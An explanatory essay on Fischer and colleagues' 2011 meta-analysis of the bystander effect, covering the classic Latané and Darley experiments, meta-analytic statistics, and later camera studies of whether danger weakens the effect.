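# Fischer et al.'s 2011 meta-analysis of the bystander effect

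## What was known about bystanders before 2011?

In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled experiments from the 1960s to 2010 on the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present than when alone. The data came from more than 7,700 participants and gave 105 independent effect sizes, which measure how far two conditions in an experiment differ. The presence of others reduced helping modestly overall (g = −0.35, where g is the difference in standard deviations), and by less when the emergency was dangerous.

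The definition of the bystander effect concerns the probability that a given bystander helps, called the individual helping rate. A victim is concerned instead with the probability that at least one person present helps. That probability can rise with the size of the crowd even as each member becomes less likely to act. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, complained that writers often fail to distinguish the two probabilities, and that some textbooks define the bystander effect only by the victim's chance of getting help.

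### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began the research on bystanders after Kitty Genovese was murdered in Queens, New York, in March 1964. Two weeks after the murder, the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched the attack without calling the police. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) examined the trial transcripts and found no evidence that there were 38 witnesses, that they watched the murder or that they did nothing. They add that the bystander experiments stand whether or not the story is true.

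In one of the first experiments, from 1968, Latané and Darley invited people to discuss life at an urban university and asked them to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room first. While the participants wrote, the experimenters let smoke into the room. Some participants were alone, some sat with two other real participants, and some sat with two confederates. The confederates worked for the experimenters but posed as participants, and they stayed passive. Urschler (2016) writes in *To help, or not to help, that is not the only question* that 75% of the people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 38% in the groups of real participants and 10% of those with passive confederates.

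The middle figure is a share of groups, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. According to the online psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico, somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting and ignored one another, at least one would report the smoke in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. On the same assumption, three groups in eight implies that each person had around a 15% chance of reporting, close to the 10% that Latané and Darley saw beside passive confederates. So real strangers held each other back almost as much as confederates told to do nothing did.

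### Five steps to helping

In 1970 Latané and Darley described five steps in a bystander's decision to help in an emergency. The bystander must complete them in order, and one who stops at any step does not help. Urschler gives the example of a person listening to music at a bus stop when two boys in a group of teenagers start to push each other.

1. Notice the event. The music, or simple hurry, may prevent this.
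2. Interpret it as an emergency. The boys may be pushing for fun.
3. Take responsibility. Someone else at the stop could step in.
4. Judge one's competence. The bystander needs some way to calm the boys or the strength to part them.
5. Decide to act. Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* lists worries about danger, the law and embarrassment as things that can still stop a person here.

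Much of this model also applies to a bystander who is alone. To explain the bystander effect, Latané and Darley named three ways other people can interfere: pluralistic ignorance, diffusion of responsibility and evaluation apprehension.

Pluralistic ignorance acts at the second step, when people take one another's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. The person at the bus stop, unsure about the boys, sees that the others look calm and concludes that it is a game, while they may be concluding the same from his calm face. The smoke experiment fits this well, since smoke in a waiting room could mean a fire or a faulty heater. If this account is right, the process should weaken once an emergency is obvious. Clark and Word tested something close to this in 1972, in an experiment that Urschler recounts. A confederate dressed as a caretaker carried a ladder and some blinds past people who were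 filling in forms, and a few minutes later they heard a loud crash. People in groups helped less than people alone when they heard only the crash, but the bystander effect did not appear when groans of pain followed it.

Diffusion of responsibility acts at the third step, where each person feels less responsible because others could also act. Urschler describes a lone bystander as having 100% of the responsibility and each of ten bystanders as having 10%. Nobody has measured responsibility in such units, but in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) staged a seizure to test whether responsibility falls as the number of bystanders rises.

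Their design followed the newspaper version of the Genovese case, in which each neighbour could see lights in other windows but could not tell what anyone there was doing. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. Every other voice was a recording. One of the voices mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could neither speak to the other listeners nor learn how they were reacting. Because participants could not mistake other people's calm for a sign that nothing was wrong, pluralistic ignorance could have little effect, leaving the belief that others had heard as the main influence.

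Merely believing that others could hear the victim made participants less likely to report his seizure and slower to do so. Of those who thought they alone could hear him, 85% left their room to report it before his voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Average response times across the three conditions rose from 52 to 93 to 166 seconds. All the participants who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the largest groups did.

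Many of the people who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that these people had never decided against helping and were still torn between wanting to help and fearing that they would overreact. Participants in the larger groups said that they knew others were listening but that this had made no difference to them. They had helped less often than participants in smaller groups, however, so asking bystanders for their reasons looks like a poor way to find out what stopped them.

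A 1988 experiment by Baumeister, Chesner, Senders and Tice, which Urschler also reviews, provides more direct evidence for the role of responsibility. The experimenters led some participants to believe they were the leader of their group and others to believe they were ordinary members. When an emergency followed, the leaders were more likely to step in, as one would expect if their role had kept responsibility from spreading across the group.

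Evaluation apprehension is the fear of being judged by onlookers for acting wrongly. It fits best at the fifth step, where embarrassment can stop a person who has already accepted that help is needed. Urschler's example is a bystander who fears that the others will laugh if he fails to settle such a simple quarrel, which suggests that doubts about one's own competence, at the fourth step, can add to the fear. The early experiments provide less evidence about this process than about the other two. In the smoke-filled room, a participant might have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, but he might equally have done so because the others' calm persuaded him that there was nothing to report. Both explanations predict the same result.

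The presence of others may also interfere with the first step, noticing the emergency. In the smoke experiment, according to CNM, people in groups took about 20 seconds to notice the smoke, compared with about 5 seconds for people alone. None of the three processes obviously explains that delay, because people who have not yet seen the smoke cannot misinterpret it or leave it to others to act.

### The 1981 review

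By 1981 there were enough experiments for Latané and Steve Nida to review them. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* reports that, in 48 of the review's 56 comparisons, people who were alone helped more often than people in groups. Overall, about 75% of people helped when alone and under 53% helped in groups.

Using the tables in that review, Stalder confirmed that the individual helping rate fell as groups grew, whether or not the bystanders could see or talk to one another, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.53. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the rate fell by the same amount with each added bystander, and 0 that the rate and group size were unrelated.) Latané and Nida had also reported that the drop was larger when bystanders were in contact. Their explanation was that separated bystanders are subject only to diffusion of responsibility, while those in contact are subject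 to all three processes.

The victim's chance of help was a murkier matter. Latané and Nida concluded that a victim generally does better with a single witness. In many of the experiments, though, the "group" consisted of one real participant and some confederates or recorded voices, so nobody could observe how often such a group would have produced a helper. They had to estimate it. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance that at least one helps is

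1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Darley and Latané had used the same formula for the seizure experiment. With one bystander, the victim had an 85% chance of getting help before his voice cut out. With two bystanders, who each had a 62% chance of helping, the victim's chance was 86%, and with five, who each had a 31% chance, it was 84%. The individual helping rate was almost two thirds lower with five bystanders than with one, yet the victim was about as likely to get help. He waited longer for it, though. Darley and Latané calculated that during the first minute he would have been considerably more likely to get help with one or two listeners than with five.

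Stalder found a small error in how Latané and Nida had averaged victims' chances of getting help from separated bystanders. They had compared 89% for groups with 84% for single bystanders and found no significant difference. The 84% should have been 82%, as Nida confirmed, and with that correction victims were significantly more likely to get help from a group. For bystanders in contact with one another, the result depended on the method. Victims still did better with a single bystander when all groups were compared with single bystanders, but the correlation between group size and the victim's chance of getting help was close to zero. The safest reading is that the 1981 review established that individuals help less often when others are present, but did not settle whether a victim is better off with one witness or several.

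### What the review could not answer

A meta-analysis pools the results of many separate studies to answer one question. The analyst usually converts each study's result into an effect size on a common scale, then averages these, giving more weight to the studies that measured the effect more precisely, which are mostly the larger ones. The analyst then looks for moderators, which are features of the situation or the study that make an effect larger or smaller. In a 2002 field study that Urschler describes, Chekroun and Brauer had a confederate draw graffiti in a shopping-centre lift or throw a plastic bottle into the bushes of a public park. Onlookers were less willing to object to the graffiti when others were present than when they were alone, but company made no difference in the park, which people valued almost as their own front garden. The onlooker's personal stake would then be a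 moderator of the bystander effect. With enough studies, a meta-analyst can test such a feature across all of them, including studies whose experimenters never varied it.

Stalder and Urschler both call the 1981 review a meta-analysis, which it was in a loose sense, but Fischer and colleagues held that it was "not a quantitative meta-analysis in the modern sense". Their likely reason is that a tally of 48 comparisons out of 56 shows the direction of an effect but not its size, because a gap of five percentage points counts as much as a gap of fifty. Latané and Nida also gave every comparison equal weight in their analyses, however many people had taken part. They knew that this mattered. Stalder notes that the victim's chance of help was slightly higher with a lone bystander in the unweighted figures, but slightly higher with a group in the weighted ones. Fischer and colleagues listed statistical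 tests of possible moderators among their own paper's main contributions.

Danger was the moderator that most interested Fischer et al., but the older experiments had left a gap that no reanalysis could fill. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *The unresponsive bystander* that researchers had worked mainly with non-dangerous, non-violent emergencies. Gross makes the same observation about Latané and Darley's first laboratory studies in *Bystander intervention*. The smoke might have meant a fire, but a participant only had to leave the room to report it, and a student who heard the seizure only had to walk down a corridor to find the experimenter's assistant. Darley and Latané had put physical harm first among the fears that might hold back the witness of a stabbing. Most of the experiments that followed removed that fear, so they left open whether the presence of others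 would have the same effect on a bystander who could get hurt.

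## How large is the effect, and what does the number mean?

Fischer and colleagues averaged 105 independent effect sizes, which people often misreport as 105 studies. Effect sizes are independent when no participant counts towards more than one of them, so a single paper can supply several. Clark and Word staged a ladder accident in two versions, one with groans of pain and one without. If different people faced the two versions, each version gives a separate comparison of people alone with people in groups. The seizure experiment also allows two comparisons, one listener against two and one against five, but the same lone participants would count in both, so an analyst has to merge the comparisons or drop one.

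The 7,700 participants average about 73 per effect size. *Dari Mengabaikan ke Menolong* (Fahmi, 2017), an Indonesian review of bystander research, reports 72 students in the seizure experiment, so that study was about average in size. Samples this small give imprecise results individually, which is the main reason for pooling them.

### From single experiments to an average

For one experiment, Hedges' g is

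g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / S,

where M₁ is the average amount of help in company, M₀ is the average amount from people alone, and S is the standard deviation within the two groups, pooled as follows:

S² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2).

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of participants in the two groups, and s₁ and s₀ are the groups' standard deviations. Small samples slightly exaggerate differences, and J corrects for this. With N participants in total, J is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), or 0.99 for 73 people and 0.96 for 20.

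The formula suits outcomes such as response time, with the sign reversed because a longer delay means less help. When the outcome is whether the participant helped, an analyst can compare the odds of helping in the two conditions and convert the result to g. Fahmi notes that experimenters typically record both outcomes. The average of −0.35 may therefore combine differences in how many people helped with differences in how quickly they responded, and any conversion to helping rates is approximate.

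To combine the experiments, the analyst takes a weighted mean:

M = Σ WᵢYᵢ / Σ Wᵢ, with Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ.

Yᵢ is the effect size from experiment *i*, and Vᵢ is its error variance, the square of its standard error. *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the weights with an aptitude test whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean score of 200 students has an error variance of 400/200 = 2, and the mean score of 800 students has an error variance of 0.5, so the larger sample gets four times the weight.

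These are the weights of a fixed-effect model, the kind Fischer et al. used. It assumes that every sample estimates the same true value, as if all the students attended one college, so that only sampling error makes the results differ. Suppose instead that each sample comes from a different college, and the aim is to estimate the average for all the colleges in California. The colleges' true means now differ as well, and testing 800 students at one of them reveals little about the others. A random-effects model allows for this by adding the variance between the true means, T², to the error variance of every sample:

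Wᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + T²).

In Borenstein and colleagues' example, most of the true means lie within 2.5 points of 100, so T² is about 1.6. The sample of 800 then gets only 1.7 times the weight of a sample of 200. With four samples of 200 and one of 800, the standard error of the average rises from 0.5 to about 0.8.

Bystander experiments seem too varied to share a single true effect. The participant might face smoke in a waiting room, a stranger's seizure or graffiti in a lift, and the other people there might be passive confederates or friends. Fischer and colleagues found that the effect varied with features like these, which it could not do if the true effect were the same in every study. Their fixed-effect model is defensible if −0.35 is only a summary of the 105 results they had, but most people who quote the figure want to know what would happen in an emergency that nobody has studied.

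Rough arithmetic suggests that a fixed-effect model is probably good enough for concluding that company reduces helping on average, but a poor guide to any particular case. The paper's abstract gives no confidence interval, but when the two groups in each experiment are equal in size, the error variance of g is about 4/N. With 7,700 participants, the standard error is then about 0.023, and the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to −0.31. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that true effects vary between situations with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the 105 effect sizes were equally precise, the interval for the average would widen to between −0.42 and −0.28, still well below zero. But most of the true effects would be spread between −0.94 and +0.24, and in about one situation in eight company would *increase* helping. The average could also move somewhat under a random-effects model, because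 small studies would gain weight.

The real spread depends on the heterogeneity of the results, the variation beyond what sampling error would produce. The abstract gives no figure for heterogeneity, doesn't state the rules for including experiments, and doesn't mention a check for publication bias, which arises when studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large difference, so a preference for significant results fills journals with small studies that exaggerate the effect. Analysts usually check for this by plotting effect sizes against their precision to see whether small studies with weak results are missing. If they were missing from the bystander literature, the true average would be closer to zero than −0.35.

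### What −0.35 means for a bystander

An effect of a third of a standard deviation is easier to picture as a change in the odds that somebody helps. Multiplying g by π/√3 (about 1.81) gives a log odds ratio of −0.63, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.53. The odds that a person helps when others are present are therefore a little over half the odds that the same person helps alone. Someone with a 75% chance of helping alone has odds of 3 to 1. When others are present, the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1, a 61% chance.

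The conversion assumes that the decision to help reflects an underlying continuous inclination, which follows a bell-shaped (logistic) curve of the same width in both conditions. This assumption simplifies the calculation, but the answer seems about right. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) used the meta-analysis to choose a plausible effect size when calculating how many recordings of street conflicts they needed. They settled on an odds ratio of about 1.75, which is 0.57 when inverted to match the direction used here.

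The experiments that made the bystander effect famous found far larger differences, so people who know only those experiments will expect too large an effect. The same conversion in reverse gives g = −0.69 for the fall in helping from 85% to 62% in the seizure experiment, and −1.40 for the fall to 31% when participants thought that four others were listening. The smoke-filled room experiment with passive confederates gives about −1.8. Even the overall helping rates in Latané and Nida's 1981 review, 75% alone and under 53% in groups, imply an effect of −0.54 or stronger.

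### What it means for the victim

If two bystanders each have a 61% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that neither helps is about 15%. The victim therefore has an 85% chance of getting help, up from 75% with one bystander. The same calculation works for other rates of helping by a lone bystander.

| Chance that a lone bystander helps | Chance that each helps in company | Victim's chance with two independent bystanders |
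|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 97% |
| 75% | 61% | 85% |
| 50% | 35% | 57% |
| 25% | 15% | 28% |

In every row, each bystander becomes less likely to help while the victim becomes more likely to get help. The bystander effect concerns the middle column, so a rise in the last column is compatible with it. McGill University's *The Bystander Effect Started from a Lie* mistakes such a rise for a refutation when it describes camera footage in which victims were more likely to get help when more people were present, and calls this "the exact opposite of the bystander effect".

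If a lone bystander has a 75% chance of helping, the benefit of adding a second disappears when each person's chance falls to 50%, which corresponds to a g of about −0.61. The averages from 1981 are close to that point, which may be part of why it was so hard to tell from the review whether victims were better off with one witness.

These figures assume that bystanders decide independently, which is doubtful whenever they can see each other. Pluralistic ignorance, for instance, can keep both from acting. If the two always do the same thing, the victim's chance of getting help is just 61%, worse than with a lone bystander. A second bystander is no longer an advantage once the correlation between their decisions reaches about 0.43. But the review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites evidence that bystanders calm public violence more successfully in larger groups and when they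 coordinate. The victim's chance is also higher than 85% if each bystander waits a moment and steps in only when the other does not, but the formula cannot predict which of these will happen.

The same observations can imply a large or a small bystander effect, depending on whether group members are assumed to decide independently. Once somebody in a real group has offered help, a second offer no longer means the same thing. Instead of counting helpers, Stalder explains, Latané and Nida took the share of groups in which anybody helped and used the formula to calculate an individual helping rate. In the studies with real groups whose members could see or talk to each other, 61% of lone bystanders helped, and somebody helped in 51% of pairs. If the members of a pair decide independently, 51% of pairs implies a 30% chance for each person, and g is about −0.71. If they always make the same decision,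 each has a 51% chance, and g is only −0.22.

Stalder's correction of the 1981 review found that victims were more likely to get help from groups whose members could not fully communicate than from lone bystanders, but this result also assumes that bystanders act independently. Each of those groups had only one real member, so the 89% chance of help was estimated from the formula, while the 82% for lone bystanders was observed. Independence is more believable here than elsewhere because people who cannot see each other cannot copy each other's inaction. In these studies, the victim's average chance of getting help rose from 80% with one bystander to 87% with two and 93% with five, although it did not rise at every step. The correlation between group size and the victim's chance of getting help was 0.34.

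Three studies of requests for help sent by e-mail or over the internet provide better support. Stalder reanalysed them and found that, as the number of recipients grew, each recipient became less likely to help but the sender became more likely to get help. Two of the three used real groups, so the result did not depend on imaginary bystanders. However, a student who wants an answer to an e-mail is in a very different situation from a person having a seizure, so the result may not apply to emergencies.

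Stalder suggests that diffusion of responsibility on its own may be too weak to outweigh the advantage of having more potential helpers. He also suspects that knowing others are present can remind people that they ought to help, provided they cannot see those others doing nothing. In the study where groups had the greatest advantage over lone bystanders, 43 percentage points, the participants belonged to social-service groups, which fits this idea.

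These results don't establish that contact between bystanders harms the victim. Stalder cautions that the two sets of studies may differ in other ways, and his figures for lone bystanders support this. In the studies of separated bystanders, 80% of lone participants helped, compared with only 61% in the studies of real groups in contact. Lone participants had nobody to communicate with, so something else about the emergencies must have made people readier to help in the first set.

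### Laboratory studies and older studies

The bystander effect was reportedly larger in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and in studies from before 1975 than in later ones. Neither difference appears in the meta-analysis's abstract, so explanations of them should be tentative. Urschler reports that researchers have observed the effect in the field and in virtual reality, in both sexes and in nearly all age groups, and that it is stronger in cities than in the countryside.

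One likely reason the effect is larger in the laboratory is the use of passive confederates. Fischer and colleagues found a smaller effect when the other bystanders did not know the emergency was staged, as is mostly the case in field experiments. Field conditions are also harder to control. A "lone" passer-by may believe that somebody is just around the corner, which would shrink the difference between being alone and being with others.

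McGill University offers two other reasons why laboratories and streets might differ, but neither explains this gap very well. The first is that participants may worry about ruining the experiment, as some in the seizure experiment said they had. But people who thought they were alone with the victim had the same worry, and all of them eventually reported the seizure, so the worry could enlarge the bystander effect only if it were stronger when others were present. The second is that laboratories usually simulate only one or two bystanders, whereas a city street may hold many. Each person is less likely to help in a larger group, so this difference should make the effect smaller in the laboratory.

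The simplest explanation for the decline after 1975 is that researchers began to run different experiments. The early ones involved little danger to the helper, and danger weakens the effect. If later researchers staged more dangerous emergencies, used fewer passive confederates or left the laboratory more often, the average effect would have fallen even if people still behaved as they had in 1968. The decline and the gap between laboratory and field studies might then be largely the same finding. Analysing the date, setting and danger together, rather than one at a time, could separate their effects.

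Selective publication could produce a similar trend. Large results attract more interest when an effect is new. Once the effect is well known, a study in which bystanders make no difference or encourage helping is more interesting than another confirmation. Early papers would then overstate the effect, and later ones might understate it.

The participants may have changed too. Urschler notes that the bystander effect is among the findings that introductory psychology textbooks cite most. A student who has read about the smoke-filled room experiment might recognise a staged emergency, or might be determined not to sit still. This would mainly affect experiments on students, so a similar decline in the effect among passers-by would count against this explanation. A general increase in helpfulness is a weaker explanation, because people would probably also help more when alone, and the bystander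 effect is the difference between how much people help alone and how much they help when others are present.

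## Does danger weaken the effect?

Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping risked physical harm rather than lost time or embarrassment. On average, the presence of others still reduced helping under these conditions, but by less. In "certain dangerous emergencies", they reported "non-negative" effects, meaning that the presence of others made no difference or even increased helping.

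The paper's abstract doesn't give separate averages for dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies, and they can't be worked out from the overall average of −0.35. If a third of the evidence came from dangerous emergencies, the overall average would be about −0.35 whether the effect in those emergencies was weaker (−0.20, compared with −0.43 in the others), absent (0, compared with −0.53) or reversed (+0.10, compared with −0.58).

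A few experiments would also find no reduction in helping, or an increase, by chance. If the true effect in dangerous emergencies were −0.20, this would happen in about one in five experiments with 73 participants, the average number per effect size. Reversals in individual experiments are therefore weak evidence that the presence of other people encourages helping in those situations.

### Three moderators or one?

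Danger was not randomly assigned to the studies in the meta-analysis, so other differences between them could have made the effect smaller in those that staged dangerous situations. Experimenters who staged fights, for example, may have used different confederates, worked in different places or measured help differently from those who staged accidents.

The three moderators also tend to occur together. A man attacking a woman is a perpetrator, he makes the situation dangerous, and he might hit anyone who steps in. Suppose there are 100 equally large studies, 30 of them dangerous, and only danger matters, halving the effect from −0.40 to −0.20. A perpetrator appears in 24 of the dangerous studies and 6 of the others. The average effect is then −0.24 with a perpetrator and −0.38 without one, even though the perpetrator's presence makes no difference in itself.

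The three results are therefore not three separate confirmations. An analyst could try to separate the moderators by testing them together, but that requires enough studies in which one is present without another, such as a fire that is dangerous but has no perpetrator, or somebody drawing graffiti in a lift, who is a perpetrator but may pose little danger. The fixed-effect model also makes the difference between dangerous and non-dangerous studies look more certain than it is.

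### Staged attacks

Varying the danger within one experiment avoids the problems of comparing different studies. *The unresponsive bystander* reports such an experiment, with 86 participants. According to Jarrett's *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (2005), the participants thought they were studying how men and women flirt. They watched recorded clips that they believed were a live video feed of strangers meeting in the next room. Two meetings passed without incident. In the third, played by professional actors, the man became increasingly aggressive and finally violent towards the woman.

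Some participants saw a large, powerful man and others saw a slight one. Half watched alone, and half watched with a confederate who shrugged when the trouble began and did not get involved. Urschler gives the percentages of participants who tried to help.

| Attacker | Alone | With a passive confederate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 50% | 5.9% |
| Large | 44% | 40% |

The presence of another bystander reduced helping by 44 percentage points when the attacker was slight, but by only 4 when he was large. People who watched alone helped slightly less often when the attacker was large, so the large attacker did not make people more helpful in general. Almost the whole pattern comes from the people who watched the slight attacker with a confederate beside them. That group was tiny, since its helping rate of 5.9% corresponds to one person in 17.

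The other groups had about 22 people each, so the results are very imprecise. For the large attacker, the 95% interval runs from a fall in helping of about 33 points when others were present to a rise of about 25. The estimate converts to a g of roughly −0.09, but the data are also compatible with −0.35, the average for the whole literature, so they do not show that the bystander effect disappeared.

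The difference between the two attackers is better evidence that danger weakens the effect. It is about 40 points, with an interval from just above zero to nearly 80. The interval would have included zero if one more person had helped when the confederate was present and the attacker was slight. The experiment makes it plausible that danger weakens the effect, but it is limited evidence for a general rule.

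The experiment also doesn't independently confirm the meta-analysis. Fischer, Greitemeyer and Frey co-wrote both papers, and the experiment falls within the period the meta-analysis covered, so its result is probably already among the 105 effect sizes. The results of two older experiments that researchers often cite as reversals are probably among them too.

Urschler reports that in 1976 Schwartz and Gottlieb had participants discuss a sexually embarrassing topic over an intercom. An intruder then seemed to burst in on one of the speakers, and participants heard a quarrel and a fight. Those who faced the emergency with other bystanders were more likely to intervene than those who faced it alone. The set-up resembles the seizure experiment with an attacker added, but the result was the opposite.

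Harari, Harari and White (1985) tested this outdoors in *The Reaction to Rape by American Male Bystanders*. As men walked to their parked cars, an actor jumped from the bushes and seized an actress, who screamed and called for help. The men could walk away, step in themselves or summon a police officer. Urschler reports that men in groups of two or three were more likely to intervene than men on their own.

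A group can be more likely to produce a helper even when each member is less likely to help, so whether this result reversed the bystander effect depends on whether the experimenters counted men or groups. Urschler gives the direction of the result but no percentages that would show whether the effect reversed. Men who walk to their cars together may also know each other, while participants in laboratory studies usually do not.

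A later field experiment, *The Positive Bystander Effect* (Fischer and Greitemeyer, 2013), is harder to interpret than its title suggests. Fischer and Greitemeyer staged a bicycle theft in which the thief looked either fierce or not, and a passive bystander was either present or absent. People intervened more often against the fierce-looking thief than against the other one when the bystander was present, but the thief's appearance made no such difference when the bystander was absent.

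Both comparisons are between the two thieves. Showing that company increased helping would require comparing people who faced the fierce thief alone with people who faced him beside a bystander, and the paper's abstract does not report that comparison. Urschler nevertheless cites the bicycle study as evidence that bystanders increased intervention. In the video experiment, too, helping in company rose as the attacker became more dangerous, from 5.9% to 40%, while helping among people who were alone hardly changed. But people in company never helped more than people alone.

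The 2013 study, conducted on the street rather than in a laboratory, adds evidence that the meta-analysis could not have included. It supports the idea that danger changes how people respond when others are present. But it had no physical victim, so it provides little evidence about what people do when someone is being attacked.

### Violence on camera

Experimenters cannot expose people to a real assault, but security cameras record many. Philpot and colleagues analysed 219 conflicts filmed in the inner cities of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders present. They counted a bystander as intervening if he or she made calming gestures or touches, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, consoled a victim or gave practical help to an injured person. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average almost four did.

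The three cities did not differ detectably, even though people regard central Cape Town as much less safe than the other two. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10% (95% interval 3% to 18%).

The 90.9% figure depends partly on a broad definition of intervention, since one open-handed gesture was enough. Philpot and colleagues mention an older study of official case files in which bystanders tried to mediate in only 10.8% of incidents, though they think such records miss much of what happens. Their own recordings had no sound, so their count leaves out anyone who only shouted at the fighters to stop. They also checked whether including consolation had inflated the figure. In a random sample of 85 clips, consolation was the only help in just one.

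This is strong evidence about the victim's chance of help, but not about the bystander effect, as Philpot and colleagues themselves point out. If sixteen people decide independently and each has only a 14% chance of acting, at least one will help 91% of the time. Each might have had a 10% chance or an 80% chance of acting if alone. The nine-in-ten figure is therefore compatible with a bystander effect that is weaker in dangerous situations, equally strong, absent or reversed.

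Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019), in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, looked at individuals instead. They used recordings of 81 assaults in central Copenhagen that were known to the police. Coding everybody's behaviour would have taken too long, so they coded the people who intervened and a random sample of those who did not, weighting the sample to represent everyone who did not intervene. They expected the danger to reverse the bystander effect, making each person more likely to intervene as the number of bystanders grew.

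They found the opposite, that a person was less likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. The odds ratio was 0.28, or 0.24 after they allowed for factors such as the bystander's sex, distance from the fight and whether he or she was at work. These ratios compare crowds that differ by two standard deviations, about 26 people, so 0.28 means that each extra bystander lowered a person's odds of intervening by around 5% on average. The decline was steeper in small groups, so going from two bystanders to three lowered the odds more than going from 12 to 13. The decline was clear for attempts to calm the fight, but not for attempts to join in.

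Even so, somebody intervened in 85% of the Copenhagen assaults. Suppose five bystanders each have a 30% chance of stepping in and decide independently. The victim then has an 83% chance of getting help. If each additional person lowers everyone's odds of stepping in by 5%, each of 20 bystanders has about a 17% chance, but the victim's chance of getting help rises to about 97%. The two camera studies can therefore both be right, because each person can become less likely to intervene as a crowd grows while the victim becomes more likely to get help.

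The individual helping rate can fall even if bystanders don't inhibit each other. Liebst and colleagues suggest that help may reach a saturation point, because about three peacemakers are usually enough to manage a fight. If three people always intervene, half of a group of six will help but only a tenth of a group of 30, even if everyone in the larger group is equally willing. Saturation can't explain why a participant stays seated in an experiment with passive confederates, because nobody else is helping. Researchers could test for saturation by timing each action on the recordings and checking whether people hold back mainly after others have stepped in.

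The Copenhagen result is evidence against the idea that danger generally reverses the bystander effect. It does not contradict the idea that danger weakens the effect, because all 81 incidents were violent and the study had no harmless emergencies to compare them with. The study also does not measure the difference between being alone and being with a few others, which the classic experiments tested. City-centre assaults usually have many witnesses, so it mostly compares smaller crowds with larger ones.

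Social ties mattered far more than the number of bystanders. The odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for a bystander who knew somebody in the conflict than for a stranger, with an interval from 10 to 42. Liebst and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may be an artefact, because the coders inferred many relationships from behaviour and could have taken an intervention as a sign of friendship. The coders did have police files to check the doubtful cases. Liebst and colleagues also note that the 2011 meta-analysis found that knowing the victim did not change the size of the bystander effect. That is compatible with the Copenhagen result, since friends may help much more than strangers whether or not other bystanders are present.

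### What footage cannot settle

Researchers cannot control how many people witness a street fight. A long or vicious fight may draw a crowd and also give people more reason and more time to intervene. Philpot and colleagues accounted for the length of each conflict, but they could not account for every other difference between small and large crowds. For instance, many of the bystanders in these nightlife areas had probably been drinking, and people on the busiest streets may have been the most drunk.

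Another weakness of the Copenhagen sample is that a fight bystanders calm early may never reach the police. If large crowds are especially good at calming fights, the large-crowd fights in police files would mostly be those in which few people stepped in, and the individual helping rate would appear to fall with crowd size even if it did not. The footage from the three cities is less prone to this problem because camera operators had instructions to record every conflict, including mild disagreements.

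A third camera study, *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* (Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to testing danger itself. It examined 80 filmed conflicts and found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger than when there was none. More severe danger made no further difference. According to a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers coded aggression second by second. They counted threatening gestures as low danger, punches, kicks and shoves as medium, and weapons or attacks on someone on the ground as high.

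The 19-fold difference is less surprising than it sounds, since a quarrel without aggression gives bystanders little to stop. It shows that people are more likely to intervene when there is danger, but not that danger weakens the bystander effect, which would require the influence of other bystanders to differ between dangerous and harmless moments. According to SPSP, the number of bystanders did not alter the effect of danger. This implies that danger did not alter the effect of the number of bystanders either, because both statements describe the same statistical interaction. This result is the most direct check of the 2011 claim on real violence, and it does not support the claim. However, with only 80 conflicts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

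Questionnaires about imagined violence don't resolve the matter. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* compared 806 people in Spain who imagined being the only witness with 752 who imagined other witnesses too. The second group thought bystanders slightly less responsible, but the groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they would confront the attacker, call the police or help the victim. These answers may not reflect how people would act, since participants in the seizure experiment also said that other listeners had made no difference to them, and their behaviour showed otherwise. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* found 17 studies that considered the presence of others, which discouraged intervention in some studies and encouraged it in others.

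### From "attenuated" to "does not hold"

Later papers differ in how they describe the meta-analysis's finding on danger. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* calls the effect "less pronounced" in dangerous situations, which matches the original. Liebst and colleagues write that it attenuates "or even reverses", which is fair if the reversal applies only to some situations. Urschler, whose dissertation Fischer supervised, variously describes the effect as shrinking, vanishing and reversing.

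*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (Levine, Walton and colleagues, 2025) cites the meta-analysis as proof that the bystander effect "does not hold" when an emergency is violent or dangerous, and that the presence of other bystanders can even increase helping. The claim about increased helping is close to what Fischer and colleagues reported for certain emergencies. But they found that the effect was smaller on average in dangerous emergencies, not that it disappeared.

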